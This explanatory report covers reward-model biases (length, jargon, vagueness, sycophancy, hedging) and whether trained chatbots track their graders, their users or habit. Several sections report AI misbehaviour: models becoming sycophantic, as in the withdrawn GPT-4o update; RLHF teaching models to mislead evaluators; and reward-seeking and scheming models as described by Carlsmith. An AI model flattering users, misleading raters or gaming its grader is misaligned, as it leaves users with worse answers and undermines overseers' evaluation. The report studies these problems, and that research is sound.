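# What reward-model biases reveal about whether language models track their graders or their users

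## Who grades a chatbot's answers, and what could a trained model be tracking?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a neural network that writes by predicting one small piece of text at a time. Developers train the network in stages, and in the later stages a grader scores its answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The grader may be a person, a second neural network or a short program, but it is rarely the person who asked the question and will rely on the answer.

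Graders often favour long, heavily formatted, confident or agreeable answers more than users do. Training also tends to increase these features in a model's answers, a change called amplification. Models may write this way because they have learned what their graders like and are trying to satisfy them rather than the user. But they could also do so because they misjudge their users, or out of something closer to habit, and the answers would look much the same. To tell these explanations apart, we first need to know how an answer is scored.

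### From web text to ranked answers

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. This teaches it a great deal, but continuing a web page is a different task from doing what someone asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made this point in describing how OpenAI turned its pretrained model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. Laboratories have added a lot since then but have kept the basic method.

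In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some written by the contractors themselves. Nobody has scored the model's answers yet. All the training after SFT is feedback training, which uses preferences or scores.

Writing example answers is slow and requires people capable of it. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert notes that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. So developers collect comparisons from raters, people who compare or score answers for the developer. A rater reads a prompt with several answers from the model and ranks them. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine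 contains 36 pairs. To save money, OpenAI used a single rater for most comparisons.

### Turning choices into a score

The model will go on to write answers that no rater has seen, so developers need a way to extend the raters' choices to new text. They train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The formula that ties the numbers to the choices comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

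$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that a rater will pick A about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and no gap gives 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

To fit the reward model, a training algorithm goes through the raters' choices and adjusts the network to give them a higher probability. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. If the rater chose B, the adjustment lowers A's score and raises B's.

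The formula does not include the rater's reasons. Lambert writes that its single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and even the interface. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, length raises the score by the same amount whether they found the extra material useful or were tired and mistook length for effort.

Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training data 72% of the time, and those of raters outside it 70% of the time. Two raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater would have. These figures don't measure how well the models predict users' preferences.

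### Training against the score

The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, and training shifts those probabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI ran this stage on about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. No rater reads the answers before they are scored, so anything the policy learns about people at this stage comes through the reward model.

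Without a constraint, the policy could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. OpenAI therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the score. This penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. It limits the drift, but training still rewards the policy for producing text that scores well, even if the text is strange.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lays out the algebra behind it. For any way of scoring answers there is one best policy under the KL penalty, and the relation can be inverted to derive scores from a policy. An answer's implied score depends on how much likelier the policy makes it than the starting model did. When these implied scores are used in the Bradley–Terry formula, the policy can learn directly from the raters' choices.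 In the experiments of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, DPO matched or outperformed existing RLHF algorithms. Basic DPO never scores the policy's own fresh answers, so the raters' leanings come in through comparisons that already exist.

Best-of-N draws N answers from the policy, say 16, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the policy, but the reward model's biases still affect which answer the user sees.

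These methods enlarge a bias by different amounts, and the arithmetic of that needs a section to itself.

### Software in the rater's chair

Human raters cost money and take time, and software now does much of the grading. One replacement is the language-model judge, a language model instructed to compare or score answers. RAND, an American research organisation, built an automatic grader that did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a cost several orders of magnitude lower. RAND graded answers for evaluation, not training, but the saving would also be a reason to automate grading in training.

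Human ratings may also help to build an automated replacement for the raters. A 2025 WIRED story, excerpted by Slashdot, cited internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, was using its raters to train a system that could rate answers automatically. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, however, a Google spokesperson told the Guardian that the ratings help measure how well the company's systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

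A program can check the answers to some questions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model using such checks, for example by comparing its answer to a sum with the known answer, or by running its code in a unit test to see whether it works as intended. In Lambert's account, preferences are used where there is no right answer, as when someone has to judge which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. A model may well have been trained with several graders before its public release, and what it learned from a unit test may differ from what it learned from a rater.

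Sometimes the feedback used for grading comes from users. Lambert's *Lecture 9* recounts that OpenAI drew part of the reward for an April 2025 GPT-4o update from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The updated model would validate nearly anything, and OpenAI withdrew it after three days. Even then, the grader was a reward model that OpenAI had fitted to many other people's clicks, rather than the user in the conversation.

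### Why a rater's choice is not the user's

In this report, the user is the person in the conversation whose question the chatbot is answering. A rater compares answers, usually without needing any of them. The reward model scores answers in place of the raters, and the developer is the company that trains the chatbot. "Grader" means whatever assigns the score in training, whether a rater, a reward model, a language-model judge or a unit test.

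Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged how much these parties can differ. Their raters, they wrote, "are not the users who generated the prompts", and had to infer from the prompt alone what the user had meant. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, so the developer's preferences influenced the ratings too. Many of OpenAI's customers were also building products for other people, and such a customer may want its users to spend more time on its platform than they would choose to.

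Raters and users diverge mostly for mundane reasons. One is that raters are often short of time. People who assessed answers from Google's Bard chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes for each, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which drew on reporting by Bloomberg. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Of those with an estimated time per task, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. These figures are a rough guide to chatbot rating at best, because the survey circulated through social media and worker networks and included content moderators and search raters. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023)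 point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that paying per example also encourages people to cut corners. A hurried rater can see that an answer is long and tidy much faster than they can check whether it is right.

The rater also has no stake in the answer. A user who asks about a rash or a tax form will act on the reply, so its mistakes can harm them and its needless paragraphs waste their time. The rater only has to read the reply and record a judgment. In an example from Lambert, a rater compares "Paris." with a version that adds the date the city became the capital and a mention of the Eiffel Tower, and picks the longer one. That is a defensible judgment of the two as pieces of writing, but a user doing a crossword needs only the city's name. Lambert considers it an open question whether labels collected in a workplace transfer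 to end users. Having no stake can also be an advantage, because a rater has little reason to enjoy flattery aimed at someone else and may judge a stranger's business plan more soberly than the stranger would.

Raters also have no means of checking some answers. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was meant to learn to grasp an object. The people giving feedback saw only a flat image, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight, where it seemed to be reaching the object. Similarly, in a study that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

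*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) also suggests that raters' mistakes aren't just due to a lack of effort. Evaluators judged whether a model's answers were correct, and on question-answering tasks they used their full three minutes whether the answers came from before or after RLHF. Most still made more mistakes about the post-RLHF answers (71% and 76% of evaluators in two question-answering set-ups, and 90% in a programming one). A reward model trained on judgements like these learns what raters approve of, which Casper and colleagues distinguish from what is good.

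### Six paragraphs about rice

Someone asks a chatbot whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. "Yes, once it has cooled" would be enough, but the chatbot replies with six bulleted paragraphs on portions, containers, labels, thawing, reheating and signs of spoilage. Why does it answer at such length?

One possible explanation is user-pleasing, in which the model acts on what it infers this user wants. It may have inferred, perhaps wrongly, that a person who asks about rice would like to hear about the whole subject. If so, its answer should get shorter when it is told that the person is standing at the freezer with the pan in hand. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, is a related but less innocent behaviour.

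The model may instead be acting on an internal representation of what the grader rewards. In that case, it represents the grader as favoring thorough-looking lists, and it writes the six paragraphs to get a high score. If it came to represent the grader as penalizing length, its answer should get shorter, even if the user wanted a long one. This is grader-tracking, which papers mostly call reward-seeking.

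In the learned-habit explanation, the model has no picture of what the user or the grader wants. Bulleted paragraphs scored well in training, so training made them more likely, and the model now produces them much as a person speaks with an accent. Telling the model something new about what the user or the grader wants couldn't change its answers by updating such a picture, since it has none.

The idea of grader-tracking draws a good deal on an early account in *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), which built on Cotra's description of models that play "the training game". Carlsmith described "reward-on-the-episode seekers", models that understand how their training works and value doing well by it. An episode is roughly the period whose consequences training pushes the model to consider. For InstructGPT, it was one prompt and one answer.

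Carlsmith compares these models to engineers at a widget firm. One engineer tries to make the widgets the firm wants. Another wants good performance reviews and makes good widgets to get them. A third is trying to make a slightly different widget, and gets good reviews because the two designs are similar enough. Anyone who saw only the widgets would have trouble telling the three engineers apart.

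The analogy fits the rice answer imperfectly. Carlsmith assumes models that make plans in pursuit of goals, and worries mainly about schemers, which seek reward now to gain power later. A model can have a habit of writing bullet points without having any goal. Carlsmith does accept, following Turner and others, that reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded actions more likely without determining which goals the model ends up with, if any. But Carlsmith also thinks it natural to suspect that those goals will be close to reward, since such goals produce highly rewarded behaviour.

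Even specialists conflate pleasing users with tracking graders. In a comment that Carlsmith prints, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes a model that pursues human approval as a "sycophant/reward-maximizer". But a sycophant in the ordinary sense seeks approval from the person in the conversation, while a reward-maximiser seeks it from the rater, who may have finished rating months earlier.

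*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes grader-tracking from habit by defining a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. This definition excludes, for example, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by looping endlessly and crashing into targets for points, without ever finishing the race. The program earned plenty of reward but had no awareness that it was in training. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp, and that one model might follow rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat but reason about graders on coding tasks. The explanation that fits the rice answer may therefore not fit the same model's code.

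### Where grader and user part

Most of a model's behaviour doesn't help us choose between the explanations. The right answer to a sum, for example, satisfies the user and scores well, and a model could also produce it from habit. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model pursuing the grader's judgement behaves identically to one pursuing the developer's intended objective as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

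We can look for evidence of what a model tracks where grader and user are likely to disagree, such as on length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user. Lambert names sycophancy, verbosity and formatting as biases in the preference data that training amplifies in the model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues add that models can sound confident when they are wrong and get better feedback for it. Suppose users want one sentence about rice, but the grader favours six paragraphs, and the answers get longer during training. The users' wishes did not cause that change. The model may write longer answers because it represents the grader internally, or the scores may have shaped its behaviour without any such representation.

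## How far do reward models' preferences depart from people's?

Reward models tend to give long answers high scores, but that doesn't show that they reward length itself. Long answers often contain more useful material, so a grader that responded only to usefulness would also score them higher on average. To measure the effect of length, researchers need to compare two versions of the same answer that differ only in length.

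### Rewriting an answer twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make such pairs. The paper first shows how a simple comparison goes wrong. Suppose we want to know whether a reward model responds to positive sentiment, and the negative answers in our dataset contain more typos. If we compare the average scores of positive and negative answers, we will attribute the effect of the typos to sentiment, and a reward model that ignores sentiment could look very sensitive to it.

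The obvious remedy is to have a language model rewrite each answer and change only the feature of interest, but rewriters change other things too. GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to leave everything else alone. Reber and colleagues had it rewrite a typo-filled film review that began with a vowel so that it began with a consonant. The score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because the typos had gone. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite wrongly suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, whereas comparing the two rewrites, both free of typos, correctly shows that it has no effect.

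The method therefore ignores the original and takes the difference between the two rewrites. For an answer that started without the feature, the estimate is

$$\delta = r(\text{rewrite with the feature}) - r(\text{that rewrite, with the feature removed again})$$

and the average of δ over many answers is the effect of the feature on the score. Reber and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. The rewriter's stray changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score without interacting with the feature. The first assumption seems shakier for length than for vowels, since padding a text and cutting it are different jobs and probably go wrong in different ways.

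Reber and colleagues tested double rewriting on a case where the right answer was known to be about zero. They put typos into a growing share of the words in reviews whose first letter was a vowel. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, while the estimates from the simple comparison and the single rewrite moved further from zero as the typos increased. On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length than double rewriting did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of careless measurement.

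### Five features, a hundred pairs each

Even when a controlled experiment shows that a feature affects a reward model's score, the reward model may not be wrong, because people may like the feature just as much. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares how graders and people judge the same rewritten pairs of answers. It covers five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In response to a question about the benefits of exercise, for example, a jargon-heavy answer says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", and a sycophantic one congratulates the user on an insightful question.

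To test length, structure and jargon, they took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. To test sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that carry an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The 100 vagueness questions were about research on language processing, and people had written 78 of them. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to magnify one feature, and then rewrote it again to remove that feature. The graders and the people compared the two rewrites.

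The graders were four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons (Skywork, version 0.2), and three language-model judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues computed two numbers for each feature. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the grader favours the magnified version in pair $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. Then

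$$\text{skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{disagreement rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|m_i-h_i\right|$$

Skew is how often the grader picks the magnified version, and people's skew is computed from $h_i$. The disagreement rate, which the paper calls miscalibration, is the share of pairs on which the grader and the majority of people choose differently. A reward model and people can have the same skew and still disagree on every pair. For example, if a reward model picks the longer answer in only the first 50 of 100 pairs and people pick it in only the last 50, both have a skew of 50%.

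### What the graders favoured

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They also chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs. For both vagueness and jargon, they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of pairs. So length bias persisted under double rewriting, at least when measured against people's choices.

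Structure came out differently. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, which sounds like the worst bias of all, but people chose it about as often, and disagreement was only about 15%. This makes lists a poor clue to what a trained model is tracking. Jargon and vagueness would be better clues. (The appendix prints an instruction about removing agreeable language where the one for removing structure should be. It's probably a copying slip, but if GPT-4o really received it, the structure pairs didn't test structure cleanly.)

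On sycophancy, the type of grader mattered. People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, the reward models slightly less often, and the language-model judges in about 75–85% of pairs. A policy trained against one of these judges would be under much more pressure to flatter than one trained against one of these reward models, even if the same developer built both. These 100 pairs are a small part of the evidence on how much human raters favor agreement.

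Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices. On average, more of a feature made the reward model more likely to choose an answer (a correlation of +0.36) and made people slightly less likely to (−0.12). These correlations are less likely to mislead than those in ordinary data, because the rewriting kept most other things the same.

To find where the reward models got these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 comparisons from the models' training data. Raters had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. The researchers conclude that reward models magnify slight preferences in their data. The jargon results don't fit this conclusion well, because the reward models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, less often than the raters in the training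 data. People's choices changed much more, from 54.4% in the training data to 20.9% on the rewritten pairs. In ordinary text, jargon often comes with expertise. The reward models may have learned this association correctly, then given credit for jargon in the rewritten pairs even though it came with no added expertise.

### How solid is the human side?

The 39.4% disagreement rate is easier to interpret alongside how often people disagree with each other. Pairs of OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT disagreed about 27% of the time on ordinary comparisons, so some disagreement is expected. Chance provides another baseline. If a reward model and a group of people each independently picked the agreeable answer half the time, they would disagree on 50% of pairs, and the observed figure for sycophancy was 40.6%. So although they favor agreeable answers at similar rates, they often disagree about which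 agreeable answers are good. For structure, independent choices at 89.5% each would produce disagreement on about 19% of pairs, not far above the 15% observed. The reward model and people both nearly always prefer lists, but there is little sign that they agree on the exceptions.

The human votes were also unreliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so it cannot fall below 67%. It was 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy, which means all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three people tossing coins would agree 25% of the time, though this comparison is rough because raters could also call a tie. Such unreliable majorities limit how well any grader could match them. The skews are more trustworthy than the disagreement rates because errors in single votes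 partly cancel in an average. Random errors would also tend to pull people's skew towards 50%, so their real dislike of padding may be stronger than the 33.7% figure suggests.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared graders with raters, not users, since none of the raters needed the answers. For four of the features, they recruited raters in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and told them that each study should take three to four minutes. For vagueness, where the questions called for expertise, the three raters were the paper's authors.

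Chatbot Arena's votes come closer to users' preferences, because visitors there ask their own questions. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of Arena answers in which the visitor had voted for the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models gave the visitor's choice the higher score in only 32.8% of pairs on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The individual models ranged from 20.3% to 50.7%. Because Liu and colleagues kept only pairs where the visitor chose the shorter answer, these figures don't measure how often users prefer shorter answers.

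### Can a bias overturn a real difference in quality?

In the rewritten pairs, the two answers are meant to be equally good apart from one feature, so even a weak preference can decide the choice. In practice, one answer is usually better. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with pairs where people had picked a winner. They rewrote the better answer to weaken a feature and the worse answer to add it, then counted how many of a grader's correct verdicts flipped.

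Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, reversed its choice on only 8.1% of the sycophancy pairs. This is compatible with the 75–85% above if flattery decides between closely matched answers but seldom makes a judge prefer a clearly worse one. Zhou and colleagues also discarded pairs on which another language model no longer agreed with the original human choice, which probably removed some of the closely matched pairs.

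Reward models have improved as well. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, one of the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, flipped on 20.6% of Zhou and colleagues' pairs, while its two successors of the same size flipped on 11.4%. Among the stylistic features, the successors still flipped most often on attractive formatting, in 20–22% of cases, down from 46.8%.

### Right answers as the yardstick

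*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) also tested three of the successors, from the newer Skywork series, along with one model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older model from 2023 based on a network called DeBERTa. Four of the five were at or near the top of the field at the time. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, which avoids the problem of unreliable votes but means that the results show departures from correctness and don't directly measure departures from people's preferences.

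To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues used school maths problems. They paired an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). A reward model unaffected by length would pick the correct solution equally often either way. For confidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of the correct answer and measured how much less often the reward model preferred it to a wrong one. For sycophancy, they had the user suggest a wrong answer, and used only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested nothing.

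| Reward model | Picks correct solution, concise | Picks correct solution, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with a user who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
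| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

The old model did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise, and seemed good at maths when the correct solution was also the longer one. The four newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected, since padding the correct solution lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 25 points. Some of that loss may come from other changes the rewriter made, because Fein and colleagues rewrote the text only once here.

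The AllenAI model also shows how correlation can mislead. Its scores rose with length on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, and the rank correlation of 0.37 would wrongly suggest that it rewards padding. The direction of a bias also matters when judging whether a language model tracks its grader or its users. Unless we know which grader the model trained against, we can't say which change in length would count as tracking it.

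Hedging a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. The models also gave hedged answers lower scores when the answer was wrong, where doubt would have been appropriate. On multiple-choice maths, the four newer models scored a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged one less than 6% of the time.

Fein and colleagues' sycophancy figures look worse than those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues varied how agreeable an answer sounded. Fein and colleagues tested whether a user's mistake could stop a model from giving its highest score to an answer that would otherwise have received it. This happened 24% of the time in the best of the five models.

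Answer order also affected accuracy. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option across positions A to D, the standard deviation of accuracy over the four positions ranged from under 1 point to about 28, depending on the model and the subject. The old model favoured the last option, while the newer ones tended to favour the first over the last.

The fifth bias concerns the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more predictable an answer was to one model, say Qwen2.5-7B, than to a panel of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4, and all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. This evidence is weaker than the rest because nobody rewrote the answers to hold their quality fixed, so Qwen-like answers may simply have been better.

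### Which repairs worked

Before a reward model produces its score, it turns the answer into a long list of numbers, its activations. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to get a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that stands for length. They then removed that direction from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of every answer before scoring it:

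$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

This correction requires no retraining, and it worked very well for some biases. The AllenAI model's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and the old model's spurious 83.7% accuracy fell to 46.6%. The average penalty for hedging almost disappeared. Answer-order bias improved for some models and hardly changed for others. When Fein and colleagues combined the corrections, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

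Sycophancy was hard to correct. Removing the direction for agreement often made the reward models less willing to side with users who were wrong, but it also made them less willing to side with users who were right. When the AllenAI model had a maths question wrong and the user supplied the correct answer, it accepted the correction 96.3% of the time before the change and 27.6% afterwards. The reward models don't seem to store justified and unjustified agreement separately. Fein and colleagues don't expect this kind of simple correction to work for model-specific style either.

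Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data instead, with a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. Then they trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added some ordinary comparisons. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the graders' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed.

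Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. These are the only changes whose 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. For length, disagreement fell by 3.4 points, with an interval running from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise. The reward models chose the longer answer less often, but they agreed with people on individual pairs only slightly more often.

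Disagreement rose slightly for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The added examples can only teach a reward model to score a feature lower, and it had not favored these two more than people did to begin with. Correcting one bias can also shift bias to other features. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a correction for length is most likely to interact with sycophancy and expressed confidence. Liu and colleagues' newer method tries to avoid fixed corrections by choosing which features to correct for each new set of answers. It raised agreement with the Arena visitors from 32.8% to 50.8%, about what random guessing would achieve on those pairs.

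## Do users want longer and more formatted answers?

People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study usually rejected the longer version of an answer, but that version was meant to add words without adding value. In ordinary use, a longer answer often contains more information, and users may want it. We need to know whether users dislike long, heavily formatted answers before we treat such answers as a sign that a model isn't serving them.

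### A reward for length alone

Researchers noticed early on that RLHF made answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent benefit came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and machine-made preferences about dialogue. They counted length in tokens, pieces of text a little shorter than a word on average. On the general questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens after SFT to 230 after RLHF.

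To separate the effect of length from other changes, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after RLHF within each bin. If RLHF had taught the model to write better answers of the same length, rewards would have risen within bins. On the general questions, only 2% of the total gain in reward came from within bins. The share was 27% for dialogue and 53% for the technical questions, where the SFT answers were already near the length limit, so they had little room to grow.

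Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

Here L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for the general questions. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. Twelve simulated annotators, all running on OpenAI's models, compared each trained model's answers with the SFT model's. On the general questions, the model trained for length won 56% of the time and the model trained with the ordinary reward model won 58%. The two win rates were 64% and 63% for dialogue, and 59% and 58% for the technical questions.

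Length can't be the whole explanation, although Singhal and colleagues acknowledged that the simulated annotators might favour long answers. When the researchers drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, these answers averaged 141 tokens on the general questions but won only 48% of the time. The model trained for length did better with an average of 118 tokens, so the training must have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, which made more descriptive writing the easier way to reach the target.

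Much of what the ordinary reward model had learned from human raters was also about length. When Singhal and colleagues rebalanced the general-question comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The models were small and no person judged the final answers, so the experiment is better evidence about reward models and automated judges than about users.

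### Taking length out of the score

Length also distorted automatic evaluation. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. Its designers had not corrected for length because they found that people showed similar biases on the data they analysed. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a developer could exploit this. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

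Their correction starts with a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b)=\sigma\left(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

σ turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term measures how good model m is compared with the baseline b. In the second, the two ℓs are the answers' lengths and s is the standard deviation of the difference between them. Tanh levels off, so once one answer is much longer than the other, further length adds little. The third term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers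 were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 scored 41.9% and 51.6%.

Correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's visitors also tend to vote for longer answers, so if AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had given length the same weight as they did, the correction should have made the two rankings agree less. The improvement suggests that the judge gave length more weight than people did, although with only 38 models to compare, the evidence is modest (p = 0.07).

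### Answers that doubled in length

Answers still get longer in recent training runs. Li, Lou and colleagues (*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, 2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, using prompts from Chatbot Arena and a reward model from the newer Skywork series. On Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatically judged set of difficult prompts, its average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. On AlpacaEval, the answers of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

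This result is more surprising because, in Fein and colleagues' maths test, reward models from the same series as the one used here picked a correct solution less often when it was padded. A reward model can evidently penalise padding in maths solutions and still push a policy towards longer answers in chat.

A simple way to stop the growth is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward. Li and colleagues found that this made answers short quickly but also made them worse, because a policy can then raise its score by writing very little, whether or not the answer is any good. They multiplied the reward instead:

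$$\hat{R}=R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here ℓ is the answer's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the policy's answers to the same prompt. If α is 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A worthless answer has almost no reward to keep, so it gains almost nothing by being short. With this rule, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8, higher than the answers that were twice as long. The model could have improved just as much without the extra length, at least as scored by an automated judge.

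Output sometimes grows for reasons unrelated to a grader's bias towards long answers. Li and colleagues had switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its working before it answers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an RLHF run on a model that does write out its working. Its responses also lengthened quickly, but most of the growth was in the working. The reward model judged only the final answer, so a bias towards long text couldn't directly reward that growth. NVIDIA therefore distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The model was using more computation on each prompt to earn better rewards, as models do when they train on maths.

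NVIDIA still considered much of this reasoning redundant, since chat prompts rarely need it to be long. It added separate length adjustments for the reasoning and the answer, and verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy.

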